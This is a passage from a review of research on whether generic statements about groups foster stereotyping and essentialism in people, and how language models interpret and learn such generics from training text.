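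Noyes and Keil (2019), in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, tested adults. In their first experiment, as Neufeld and colleagues describe it, people read generics or specific statements about an invented group called Vawns. They then answered questions that measured belief in a kind, such as whether a fact about one Vawn is likely to be true of others, and belief in an essence, such as whether internal or microscopic properties cause Vawns' behavior. Generics had a large effect on belief in a kind and a small effect on belief in an essence. Further experiments showed that generics increased essentialism only when they mentioned biological traits. For example, "Men grow beards" would increase it, but a generic about what a religious group believes would not.

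Believing that a category was a kind also led people to produce more generics about it, whether they thought nature or society had created the kind. This effect did not depend on essentialism either. A parent who often says "Zarpies do this" may therefore be passing on only the belief that Zarpies are alike.

Children might start out as essentialists and learn to make this distinction only as they grow up. To test this, Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about a group called Vawnsies. Half the children heard 16 biological generics (Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk), and the other half heard 16 cultural ones (Vawnsies believe that fish talk to God). To measure whether children saw Vawnsies as a kind, the researchers showed them, for instance, a Vawnsie with freckles on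 his feet and asked whether he had them because he was a Vawnsie. The children said yes 87 percent of the time. To measure essentialism, the researchers described a baby born to a Vawnsie woman and raised by an American woman, and asked whether the child would have Vawnsie traits.

| Share of answers that the baby would have Vawnsie traits | Biological generics | Cultural generics |
|---|---|---|
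| All ages | 65% | 27% |
| Ages 6–7 | 69% | 23% |
| Ages 4–5 | 38% for both types together | 38% for both types together |

The youngest children didn't distinguish between the two types of trait, and mostly said that the baby wouldn't inherit the traits. If essentialism were their default, they should have said that the baby would inherit them all.

Rhodes and colleagues nevertheless maintain that children pay more attention to the generic form than to what it describes. In an experiment they cite, some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are born with it, and others heard that they have it because somebody teaches them to paint it. Both groups later essentialized Zarpies more than children who had heard the same explanation about a single Zarpie, so the generics made the traits seem more innate even when they cited teaching as the cause.

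This result and the one from Yale can both be true. In the 2020 study every child heard generics, and Noyes and Keil compared the answers about the baby with chance, not with the answers of children who had heard about individuals. If statements about individuals would have produced 20 percent, then generics raised the figure to 38 percent, which is still a minority. The striped-hair experiment had that comparison group, but the group heard "this Zarpie", wording that Zhang and colleagues later found to lower generalizing. Neither experiment included "most Vawnsies" or "most Zarpies".

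The two sides also use the word "essentialism" differently. Rhodes and colleagues divide it into two strands. The first is the belief that a category reflects a real division in nature, with firm boundaries and hidden similarities between members, and the second is the belief that something like blood or genes causes those similarities. They object to drawing negative conclusions about generics from a study that examines only one strand. Noyes and Keil would call part of the first strand "belief in a kind". Neufeld and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the Yale findings, admit that some of the questions could measure either belief in a kind or essentialism. Noyes and Keil measured belief in a kind partly by whether people agreed that all Vawns are basically the same underneath, and many psychologists would call that agreement essentialism.

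### Changing the explanation instead of the wording

If people can hear a generic and think of upbringing, a hint about the cause might stop them from essentializing. Nadya Vasilyeva, Alison Gopnik and Tania Lombrozo told adults and children aged five and six that a group of children tended to play a certain invented ball game. Some participants got background that pointed to the players' nature, and others got background that pointed to a structural cause, the players' surroundings. Neufeld and colleagues report that both age groups readily gave structural explanations when the background suggested them. In a later study with children aged three to eight, structural cues also significantly reduced essentialist expectations.

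Without such cues, most participants explained the generic by the nature of the group. This tendency was stronger in younger children, but Vasilyeva and Lombrozo also found it in adults who read about a fictional group of immigrants. They concluded that structural readings of generics about social groups are easy to induce but are not people's usual reading. So the experiments support part of each position. A generic doesn't force an essentialist explanation, but it allows one, and people tend to choose it. Again, the experiments didn't test whether people would respond the same way to "most Zarpies play this game."

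Using invented groups may also make structural cues seem better at reducing essentialism than they are. In their second experiment, Shapira and colleagues presented generics about invented groups or about real ones such as Mexican immigrants, sometimes with a structural explanation. The explanation reduced essentialism about the invented groups but slightly increased it for the real ones. Perhaps people already have an explanation in mind for a real group, and a sentence about the group's circumstances reminds them of the stereotype without displacing it. Rhodes and colleagues likewise note that children have trouble with structural explanations that contradict what they already believe.

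### Accepting a little and inferring a lot

A generic could also spread stereotypes without anyone thinking about essences, if speakers needed little evidence to accept it and listeners took it to cover nearly everyone. Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman reported such a gap in 2010. They told some people that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of lorches, an invented animal, had purple feathers, and asked whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. They gave other people the generic and asked what percentage of lorches had purple feathers. People accepted the generic at an average prevalence of about 69 percent, but those who were given it inferred an average of about 96 percent. For "most lorches have purple feathers" the two figures were 77 and 78 percent, so the gap seemed specific to generics.

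The lorches were animals, and people might treat generics about human groups with more caution. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, repeated the test with 213 American adults, who read about either animals or people living on a large island. The gap was as big for people as for animals. In a supplementary study without generics, participants expected more variation among members of the human groups than among the animals, so the generics apparently overrode that expectation. The researchers found no sign that a wish to appear unprejudiced had influenced the answers.

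However, the gap is probably not unique to generics. Cimpian and colleagues scored acceptance by averaging all the percentages at which a person called the sentence true. A person who accepts "most lorches have purple feathers" whenever more than half of them do would accept two of the five percentages tested, 70 and 90, and so score 80. But the lowest prevalence that person would accept is just over 50. The score of 80 is close to what people infer from "most", so the scoring hides a real gap. Cella and colleagues scored acceptance the same way, but they didn't test "most", so the problem doesn't undermine their comparison of people with animals.

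Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal (the last two also wrote the critical review) instead asked people to set the minimum prevalence on a continuous scale, and found a gap for generics and also for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually". This fits ordinary usage, where someone who agrees to bring "some lemons" is expected to bring more than one, although one or two might strictly satisfy the promise.

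A sentence that suggests a higher prevalence than it requires to be true misleads people only if speakers use it when the actual prevalence is near the required minimum. The traveller in the previous section overestimated how many Daxes cheat because the speaker could only use a generic or say nothing. When Reuter and colleagues gave speakers a range of sentences, cooperative speakers tended to choose one that suggested the true prevalence. Speakers whose aims conflicted with the listener's did exploit the difference between required and suggested prevalence, but they could do so with quantifiers as well as generics.

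Rhodes and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. If 25 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans support a policy, people reject "most Democrats support it" but accept "Democrats support it". "Most" can mislead too, but it requires about half the group or more, whereas a generic can be acceptable at a quarter if the comparison group is lower still. A generic therefore gives speakers more room to mislead, whether through dishonesty or carelessness. This is true only in comparison with quantifiers that require a high proportion, since "some Democrats" would be acceptable in even more situations.

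### Dangerous traits

Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that fear plays a special role in prejudice. In her account, it was too dangerous for our ancestors to wait until they knew how many tigers eat people, so the mind generalizes from a few horrifying cases, and people express those generalizations as generics. Consistent with this, Cimpian and colleagues found that adults accepted generics about invented animals when a smaller share of the animals had the trait, if the trait was dangerous or distinctive.

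The effect has not carried over well to generics about people. Tasimi and colleagues (2017) found that a striking trait made people more willing to accept generics about animals and artefacts, but not about human groups. Cella and colleagues point out that this study compared threatening traits with helpful ones, not neutral ones. If helpfulness also makes a generic about people easier to accept, the comparison would hide an effect of danger. In three preregistered experiments, reported in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found that danger does influence whether people endorse a generic, but that earlier work may have overestimated the size of the effect.

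Even if people accept "Daxes are violent" too readily, they might not expect the next Dax to be violent. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues told children and adults about invented creatures called glippets, who loved to play either with toys or with fire, and then asked about a new glippet. Participants were less willing to extend the love of fire to the new glippet than the love of toys. They also gave up the generalization about fire more readily after meeting one or three exceptions. Both results are the opposite of what the fear hypothesis predicts. But people would expect a love of fire to be rarer than a love of toys before hearing any generic. Cella and colleagues add that several of the supposedly dangerous traits threatened only the creatures themselves.

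Neufeld and colleagues suggest that people can be wary of a dangerous group without holding an exaggerated belief about it. A swimmer who knows that a shark attack is very unlikely may still stay out of the water because an attack would be so harmful. Similarly, a traveller who thinks that one in a thousand Dax innkeepers poisons guests may avoid them all without overestimating the number of poisoners. The innocent innkeepers lose business whether or not the traveller's belief is exaggerated, so an accurate belief about a group doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

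### "All ducks lay eggs"

Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg's experiment, which introduced the term "generic overgeneralization", seems to show that people interpret even sentences with explicit quantifiers as generics. Adults accepted "all tigers have stripes" and similar sentences 78 percent of the time, and sentences like "all ducks lay eggs" 51 percent of the time. They accepted "all books are paperbacks" 13 percent of the time, and its generic form, "books are paperbacks", is also false. If people were just careless about "all", they should have accepted the sentence about books too. Leslie and colleagues infer that people make generic generalizations by default and need effort to take account of a quantifier.

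The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations one at a time. They asked participants whether male ducks lay eggs, and most knew that they don't. Participants also didn't seem to take "all ducks" to mean all breeds of duck, since only 1 percent of their paraphrases mentioned subtypes. In case people were thinking only of female ducks, the researchers first told them that the world contains 431 million ducks. Acceptance of the duck sentences then fell from 51 to 30 percent, and of the tiger sentences from 78 to 60 percent. Acceptance of "all ducks lay eggs" fell the most, from 51 to 19 percent, when people answered the question about male ducks before judging the sentence.

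The test that produced that last number only reminded participants of something they already knew, that male ducks lay no eggs. The default, if there is one, is therefore easy to interrupt when a person already knows the relevant exception.

Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues think the other explanations together might account for the whole effect. Each control reduced it, but nobody applied all of them at once. They add that people use "all" loosely to mean "very many", and that quantifiers often cover only the things under discussion. For example, "everyone developed a rash", said after a remark about the pie, is about the people who ate the pie. To test this, they asked people to judge the sentences "all tigers have stripes", "all the tigers have stripes" and "each tiger has stripes" after reading about three tigers in a zoo. In some versions, the tigers had white coats because of a recessive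 gene. If people replace quantifiers with generics, the three sentences should be about equally acceptable. If people work out which tigers the speaker means, the white tigers should reduce the acceptability of the "each" and "all the" sentences most, because these refer more firmly to the animals in the zoo. The results, from several languages, fitted the second prediction.

Memory experiments provide better support for the idea that people turn quantified statements into generics. Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues designed a test in which people memorize some facts about "all" or "many" members of an invented animal species and other facts about the species as a whole. The test checks whether they later recall the quantified facts as generics. Rhodes and colleagues report that adults and children often make this mistake. Adults make it with "all", "most" and "many" but not with "some",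 while young children make it more often and with a wider range of quantifiers.

Neufeld and colleagues see a problem for anyone who blames generics in particular. If the mind turns "most Daxes lie" into "Daxes lie", then the quantified sentence spreads the stereotype just as well. The same default should also work against stereotypes by turning "some women are good at maths" into "women are good at maths", but this doesn't commonly happen. The memory findings weaken the second point, because adults don't seem to turn "some" statements into generics.

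### Where the two sides stand

Neufeld and colleagues, as critics, and Rhodes and colleagues, as defenders, have both set out what they take the evidence to show.

| | Neufeld and colleagues | Rhodes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of essentialist beliefs | A mixture of form, content and context | The generic form signals that a group is an objective kind, apart from what it says about the group |
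| Importance of content | Crucial | Some for adults, much less for children |
| "Most" and "many" | May have similar effects if they convey the same content | Lack some of the generic's effects, but children rarely hear them and often remember them as generics |
| Structural explanations | Cues can reliably break the link with essentialism | Worth teaching, but difficult for children and rarely their first guess |

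They agree on more than the table shows. Both accept that generics lead people to generalize, and Neufeld and colleagues don't deny that generics can lead people to essentialize. Rhodes and colleagues leave it open which components of essentialism generics promote, and suggest that belief in a natural kind may be a more consistent result than belief in an inner cause, which is close to what Noyes and Keil found. Generics also affect how people generalize outside experiments on invented peoples. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), readers took generic conclusions from research to apply more widely than conclusions in the past tense or with "might", although an earlier study of laypeople had found no difference between generics and the past tense.

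Researchers dispute whether the grammatical form itself makes people believe that a group has an inborn nature. An ingenious experiment in which children overheard an argument provides evidence that it does. In one version, a speaker said that Zarpies have striped hair and another replied, "No they don't!" In the other, the second speaker replied that only this Zarpie has striped hair. Children essentialized Zarpies more after the first argument, even though it left them with no agreed fact about Zarpies. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that generics affect beliefs about a group even when they convey no information about its traits.

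The experiment does show that children take away more than the trait a sentence states. But the second argument includes an objection to generalizing about Zarpies, which could have made children less essentialist. And two people arguing over whether most Zarpies have striped hair would also treat Zarpies as a group worth generalizing about.

Studies of family conversation are closer to everyday life. Parents who use a larger proportion of generics when they talk about gender have children with more essentialist beliefs about it, even when the generics contradict stereotypes, as in "girls play football". In the United States, parents who used more generics about race had children with more racial bias, although most of those generics conveyed information about racism. These findings count against Saul's recommendation to use such sentences to fight prejudice. She also suspects that group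 labels cause much of the harm attributed to generics, since children take carrot-eating to be a more stable trait when they hear that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" than when they hear that she eats carrots whenever she can. Yet the children's beliefs were unrelated to their parents' overall use of gender and race labels, and were related only to the proportion of those labels that were generic.

Correlations like these can't establish cause, however. Rhodes and colleagues report that parents with essentialist beliefs produce more generics. Such parents probably also choose different toys, friends and schools for their children, and any of these could pass on the belief. The studies control for how stereotypical the parents' remarks were, but not for everything else essentialist parents do.

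Overall, the evidence that generics make people generalize is strong. The evidence that they make people see a group as a coherent kind is nearly as strong, though some of it exaggerates the effect by comparing generics with statements about one individual ("this Zarpie"). The evidence that generics lead people to believe in an inborn nature more than statements with "most" do is weak, because the two studies that compared generics with quantifiers on essentialism reached opposite results.

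### What the dispute predicts about rewording

If "most" works like a generic, replacing "Daxes lie" with "most Daxes lie" should help very little. A reader would still expect the next Dax to lie, and adults in the experiment by Hoicka and colleagues expected it more with "most" than with the generic. Rhodes and colleagues hold the opposite theory but predict nearly the same result. They doubt that "most" and "many" are good alternatives for avoiding essentialism, because children tend to remember them as generics. That reason depends on human memory, so it may not apply to a language model trained on the reworded text.

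"Some Daxes lie" should do less harm on either theory, because it doesn't suggest a high proportion and adults don't tend to remember it as a generic. But it also makes a weaker claim, so any improvement might come from implying fewer liars rather than from dropping the generic form. Saul would still expect some harm. She describes a shopkeeper who told her that a friend of a friend was Asian and abused his wife. The remark was about one man and may well have been true, but by mentioning that he was Asian, the shopkeeper implied that his ethnicity had something to do with the abuse.

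## Do language models read generics as people do?

Replacing "Daxes lie" with "some Daxes lie" in training text can help only if a model treats the two sentences differently. In the worst case, the model would treat the generic "Daxes lie" as "all Daxes lie". The first studies of generics in language models tested whether models make this mistake.

### "All" statements with known exceptions

Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models like BERT, which predict a missing word from the words around it. They concluded that these models overgeneralize, much as people do when they accept "all ducks lay eggs". But Ralethe and Buys also counted a model's choice of "some" as overgeneralization. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, object that "some ducks lay eggs" is true.

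To count only real errors, Allaway and colleagues needed generics with known exceptions. What counts as an exception depends on the speaker's emphasis. A penguin is an exception to "birds can fly", but if someone stresses "birds" to correct a child who thinks squirrels fly, the exception is a bat. They wrote a prompt for each reading and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model, complete it. One prompt asked which birds can't fly and produced answers such as ostriches. Another asked when birds can't fly and produced answers such as birds with a broken wing. Further prompts asked for instances, such as types of birds that can fly. A second model then removed false statements, and purpose-built classifiers removed irrelevant ones. This left about 370,000 examples for some 17,000 generics. In a sample, human judges found 94 percent of the exceptions like the penguin valid.

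Allaway and colleagues showed models sentences such as "___ birds can fly" and asked for the five best quantifiers to fill the blank. They counted an overgeneralization if "all" or "every" was among the five. They tested four models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2) on 10,488 generics about animals. When the prompt also mentioned an exception, GPT-4 offered "all" or "every" much less often, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 offered them more often. The increase is odd, but the test sets a low bar for overgeneralization, since a person who had to name five quantifiers could easily put "all" fifth, after "most" and "many".

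In the other test, which was closer to the experiments with people, the models answered separate questions about whether they agreed with "all birds can fly" and with "penguins cannot fly". On a sample of 1,000 generics, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave the right pair of answers 71 percent of the time. When they accepted an "all" statement, they usually accepted the exception too, so not knowing the exception could explain only about 7.5 percent of these acceptances, or 2 percent of all the generics. These figures imply that the two models overgeneralized on about a quarter of the generics. The adults in Leslie and colleagues' experiment accepted sentences like "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. The comparison is loose because the sentences were different, but it gives no reason to think that these models confuse generics with "all" statements more than people do.

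### What a model concludes about the next sheep

A Dax applying for a job is more likely to be harmed by what a reader concludes about individual Daxes than by the reader's choice of quantifiers. Allaway and colleagues tested this kind of conclusion with another 1,000 animal generics. For example, they gave a model the premises "sheep have horns" and "a Yeb is a sheep" and asked whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. The invented word kept the model from relying on facts about a known breed. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the generic allows for hornless sheep. In some versions, they also included a premise about sheep whose horns had been removed for safety.

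| Model | Said the conclusion follows | Said so when the premises included an exception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% |

When given no exception, all three models applied the generic to the Yeb almost automatically. When given one, GPT-4 mostly still applied the generic, while the other two mostly did not. It is hard to say which response is better. Answering that the Yeb has horns is wrong in strict logic but sensible as an everyday guess, since nobody said it had lost them. People do not follow either standard consistently. Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier found that the number and choice of exceptions influence whether people apply a generic to a new case.

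Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 20 patterns of default reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that further information could overturn. They asked about everyday guesses and strict logic separately. In one pattern, birds fly, penguins are birds that don't fly, and Tweety is a penguin, so one should infer that Tweety doesn't fly. In another, dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a dog with three legs, but one should still infer that Fido is hairy. Each pattern came in 20 versions about real kinds and 20 about invented ones, including Zarpies who live in the ocean.

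On the 15 patterns that experts agree about, seven models gave the expert answer more than 90 percent of the time, with Claude 3 Opus highest at 96.5 percent. Seven others scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and three scored much lower. The high scores show agreement with logicians rather than with ordinary people, who often resist such inferences when the individual is already an exception to some other rule.

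Asking the models to reason step by step before answering often made them less accurate. Among models that had scored above 75 percent, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the generic as an "all" statement. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that hummingbirds drink nectar but that a hummingbird called Frank doesn't. It took Frank as evidence against the claim that all hummingbirds drink nectar, and did not infer that another hummingbird, Henry, drinks it.

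To test directly whether models distinguish generics from "all" statements, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked three versions of some questions. The simplest pattern concerns Chuck the cat:

| Premise about cats | Question | Right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute | Can we tentatively infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute | Does it strictly follow? | No | 25.1% |
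| All cats are cute | Does it strictly follow? | Yes | 74.8% |

On average, the models wrongly answered "yes" to the middle question about 75 percent of the time, as often as they rightly answered "yes" when the premise contained "all". Kirkpatrick and Sterken leave two explanations open. The models may have read the generic as "all cats are cute", or they may have failed to distinguish a tentative inference from a strict one. A model that answered "yes" to every question would also produce this result. The other patterns don't settle which explanation is right, because in several of them the "all" version contradicts itself, for example by stating that all dogs have tails and that Chuck is a dog without one.

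A model should also revise its judgment of a generic only for good reasons. *Are LLMs Classical or Nonmonotonic Reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested how models' judgments change when examples are added. According to Abassy and colleagues' summary, models responded to exceptions much as people do, but their judgments also often shifted when the examples were irrelevant or even supported the generic. Researchers who try to weaken a stereotype with counterexamples therefore need a comparison. If a model stops endorsing "Daxes are dishonest" after a story about an honest Dax, they would need to check whether a story about a dishonest Dax, or about the weather, has the same effect.

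### Which generics models accept

All twelve models that Abassy and colleagues tested rated "ducks lay eggs" as fully accurate. A model that read every generic as an "all" statement would have rejected it, since drakes don't lay eggs. Models may therefore resemble the people in Cimpian's lorch experiment, who accepted a generic on limited evidence but took it to cover nearly every lorch. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from different models and different questions, and neither Allaway and colleagues nor Abassy and colleagues gave a model both halves of the lorch test.

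Abassy and colleagues studied why language models accept some generics and reject others. They tested six small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), four larger ones, and two that reason before they answer (Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash). Each model rated the 84 generics that Ryu and colleagues had used with people and another 732 that occur in ordinary text, answering the same questions about acceptability, prevalence and cue validity as Ryu's participants. For sentences that attribute a feature to a kind, the models' acceptability ratings correlated with people's at between 0.47 and 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two reasoning models were among the best at matching people's prevalence estimates, but not at matching their acceptability ratings (correlations of 0.68 and 0.58).

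The models' trade-off between prevalence and cue validity resembled people's but was weaker. Abassy and colleagues estimated it in four ways for each model. Of the 48 estimates, 43 were in the same direction as people's. Only 14 of those were statistically significant, and none of the other five was. Prevalence and cue validity together explained between 3 and 42 percent of the variance in a model's ratings of Ryu's feature sentences, compared with 55 percent for people.

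Almost every model found a generic more acceptable when the property was characteristic of the kind, beyond what prevalence and cue validity could explain. For example, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed" although most Canadians are, and nearly all twelve models rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

Striking properties did not make generics more acceptable to the models, even though every model rated properties like carrying malaria as the most alarming. Leslie's theory predicts that strikingness helps more when the property is rare, but it did not. Some small models even tended to find generics about striking properties less acceptable. They rejected "rip tides drown swimmers", which people accept, and five of the six rejected "knives cut people" while rating it as accurate. Abassy and colleagues suspect that safety training made them reluctant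 to endorse unqualified statements about harm. These results give no sign that a few crimes would make a model accept "Daxes are violent", although none of the tested sentences describes a social group as violent.

Abassy and colleagues had the six small models explain their reasoning before rating Ryu's sentences, then compared the words in some 1,400 explanations to find influences that theories of human judgment might have missed. Explanations that ended in acceptance tended to contain words such as "correct" and "fact", while those that ended in rejection tended to contain "incorrect", "misleading" and especially "not" and "all", often in the phrase "implies all". In these written explanations, at least, the models did judge generics roughly as if they were "all" statements.

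The researchers then had all twelve models rate how factually accurate each generic is and whether it claims more than is warranted. Judged accuracy was the best predictor of acceptability in almost every model, and it accounted for most of what prevalence, cue validity and characteristicness had explained. This strong relationship is unsurprising because asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is accurate is very close to asking whether it is acceptable, although models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate. Nobody has asked people the accuracy question for comparison, so it is unclear whether accuracy affects models' judgments more than people's.

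### Changing the judgment from inside

Ratings show which factors go together, but not whether a model uses one factor to judge another. To investigate this, Abassy and colleagues intervened in the six small models. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. For each factor, the researchers found the direction in which hidden states shift when the model's rating of that factor rises and its ratings of the other factors stay the same. They then pushed the hidden state in that direction while the model was reading the question about acceptability:

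h′ = h + α · s · v

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), s is the typical distance of hidden states from their average, and α is the strength of the push, between −1 and 1. To measure the effect, they multiplied each possible rating by the probability the model gave it and added up the results:

expected rating = Σ r · p(r), for r from −3 to +3

Pushing toward "accurate" raised the expected acceptability rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points per unit of α, depending on the model. Pushing toward higher prevalence raised it by 0.47 to 1.82 points, and pushing in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. Pushing toward "claims more than is warranted", which the models had rated on the same scale, lowered acceptability in all six models, which suggests that the first two directions don't simply encode "answer with a high number".

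Strikingness hardly affects the models' judgments when it varies by realistic amounts. When the researchers gave sentences with low ratings on a factor the position of sentences with high ratings, and vice versa, strikingness changed acceptability by at most 0.07 points, while accuracy changed it by up to 1.79. A push toward "striking" did raise acceptability by 0.22 to 0.51 points. This seems to conflict with the ratings, but such a push can be much larger than any real difference between sentences.

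### Part of the kind, or merely common?

None of this shows whether a model treats a trait as part of a group's nature. The closest distinction in research on generics is between principled links, where the trait comes from the nature of the kind, and statistical links, where the trait is just common. Someone who essentializes Daxes takes the link between Daxes and dishonesty to be principled. But people can take a link to be principled without essentializing the group, because a trait can belong to a kind without being inborn, as hearing cases belongs to judges.

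*Failures and successes to learn a core conceptual distinction from the statistics of language* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024) tests whether models learn this distinction. According to Abassy and colleagues, the models largely failed to separate the two kinds of link once prevalence was controlled. Principled properties also tend to be more common, so without this control a model could seem to grasp the distinction by tracking prevalence alone.

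Abassy and colleagues got a more favourable result. Their hardest comparison was between sentences like "ducks lay eggs" and sentences like "cars have radios", because people judge the first type slightly less prevalent (69 against 74 percent). When the analysis controlled for the models' own prevalence estimates, seven of the twelve models still rated the first type as more characteristic, and the other five showed no significant difference. The seven included the two reasoning models, whose ratings differed by more than 3 points on the seven-point scale. There were only twelve sentences of each type, and the question explained the difference between characteristic and merely common properties. Passing therefore shows that a model can apply the distinction when it is explained, but doesn't show that the model draws it unprompted when reading "Daxes lie".

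If a model doesn't infer from generics that a group has a shared nature, its stereotypes would differ from an essentialist's. It might expect the next Dax to lie just because Daxes and lying occur together in its training text, without attributing the lying to anything about Daxes. A Dax could still lose a job because of that expectation, but the model would have no belief in a Dax nature that a structural explanation could displace.

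### How far a scientific generic reaches

*Generics in science communication* compares ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 192 laypeople and 240 holders of graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant rated 18 one-sentence research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". A third were generics, a third were in the past tense, and a third contained "might" or "the study suggests". Each model answered the same questions in 50 runs. Ratings went from 1 to 5, and the generalizability scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

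| Ratings of generics, compared with laypeople's | Generalizability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople interpreted generics as applying more widely than experts in the relevant fields did, and both models interpreted them more broadly still. Experts from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople. The models differed most from laypeople on credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated a full point higher on a five-point scale.

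However, this probably has little to do with generics. The gap between models and laypeople didn't shrink when the wording changed, as it should have if the generic form were responsible. In ratings of generalizability, the gap grew by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek when the conclusions were in the past tense, and stayed about the same when they contained a hedge. The models seem to give published findings high ratings regardless of wording. This may sometimes be right, since DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research that a layperson wouldn't know. Unlike answers from fifty people, fifty runs of one model show only how consistently that model answers, not whether other models would agree.

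A clearer preference for generics appeared when the researchers asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52 percent of its runs, often because the wording sounded confident and was easy to understand. Only 6 percent of the people who made a choice picked it, and some called it overconfident. DeepSeek chose it in 4 percent of its runs, so the preference isn't a general trait of language models.

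### Sentences about people

Most of this evidence concerns animals. Ralethe and Buys drew their generics from a fixed list of animals. Allaway and colleagues used part of the same collection for their tests, and excluded nationalities and professions from their other data because of concerns about bias. Kirkpatrick and Sterken say they left social groups out of their main patterns, although some of their examples mention Quakers, Republicans or adults with driving licences. *Generics in science communication* includes a few conclusions about groups, such as one linking autistic people to screen addiction and one about musicians and actors, but gives no separate results for them. Abassy and colleagues name social groups as a subject for future work.

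Ryu's sentences include a few about people, which the models treated differently from the rest. All twelve models, on average, rejected generalizations about people more strongly than Ryu's formula predicts from the models' own estimates of prevalence and cue validity. For example, the models agreed that most engineers are male, yet rated "engineers are male" as inaccurate and as claiming too much. People also reject such generalizations more strongly than the formula predicts, but by a smaller margin.

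There are at least two possible explanations for this. The models may reject "engineers are male" because they take it to mean more than "most engineers are male", perhaps that engineering is a job for men. They also rejected "lions are male", which can't be explained by avoiding offence. Alternatively, developers may have trained them not to endorse sentences that sound like stereotypes, whatever they infer from such sentences elsewhere. One could test this by telling a model that "Zarpies are dishonest" and seeing whether it trusts the next Zarpie with a wallet. The invented name shouldn't be a problem, since Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that models handled invented kinds almost exactly like real ones. But guardrails against stereotyping, which were one of their reasons for avoiding social groups, might stop a model from calling the next Zarpie dishonest even if it would choose someone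 else to hold the wallet.

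## How do statements about groups in training text become model beliefs?

Training on a sentence such as "Zarpies are dishonest" slightly changes a model's parameters, on top of the changes from the rest of the training text. The model no longer has the sentence itself when it answers, as it would if the sentence were in its prompt. Whether these changes produce a belief about Zarpies depends on what else the text contains and on what the training rewards.

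### What the text contains

The 3.18 million generics in the MGen collection come from 23 percent of Zyda, an open pretraining collection of web pages and scientific papers. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues split the documents into sentences and discarded most of them with a quick filter that required a plural noun among the first four words. They then used a grammatical analysis to keep only sentences with a plural subject and a present-tense verb. This left 14.3 million candidates without a quantifier, but many were not about a kind at all. "Blue arrows indicate acceleration", for instance, is about the arrows in one diagram. The researchers trained a small language model to tell such sentences from generics, used it to score each candidate, and kept the 22 percent that scored at least 0.8.

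Two annotators checked 300 sentences from the finished collection. They labelled 87 percent generic, 5 percent particular and the rest unclear, so false alarms are fairly rare. Omissions are probably much more common, since the method skips sentences such as "a Dax never pays his debts" and "my uncle thinks that Daxes lie". The small model also received each sentence without its context, which is sometimes needed to tell whether "players" means players in general or the ones in last night's match.

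"People" occurs 200,946 times in these generics, "women" 68,460 times, "children" 61,270 times and "men" 40,689 times. The counts include words anywhere in the sentence, so "vaccines protect children" adds to the figure for children without generalizing about them. "People", the most frequent word, occurs in at most about 6 percent of the generics. Some generics are also milder than "Daxes lie", since "tend" occurs 57,323 times and "likely" 43,303 times.

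In *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024) collected only tweets from 2022 that contained terms for social groups, such as "liberals", "trans" or "Asian people". They trained a classifier on 8,000 labelled examples and applied it to 1,071,265 tweets.

| Tweets about | Share that contained a generic | Share of those that were negative |
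|---|---|---|
| Ethnic groups | 29.8% | 72.7% |
| Political groups | 21.2% | 80.5% |
| Gender groups | 18.2% | 50.1% |
| All three | 22.4% | 74.4% |

Peters and Ojea Quintana had predicted that most of the tweets would contain generics. The true share could be even lower than the one they measured, because they counted sentences with "usually" or "often" as generics, and even headlines such as "Democrats expand lead in US Senate". It could also be higher, because they left out replies and tweets that mention another user, where people may argue about groups more. The classifier labelled 90 percent of its test examples correctly but was less reliable on the generics among them.

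Training text therefore contains many generics about people, and a good share of them are hostile. Models that write generics may add more. But most sentences that mention a group probably don't generalize about it. They report what some member did, or mention the group in passing, and a model learns from those sentences too.

### What people bother to write

A model could get a false picture of a group from text in which every sentence is true. People tend to write about what is notable and leave out what is typical, which is called reporting bias. A town clerk might record the one Dax who forged a deed but not the forty who signed their own names. "Dax" would then appear near "forged" in the clerk's files far more often than the behaviour of Daxes justifies.

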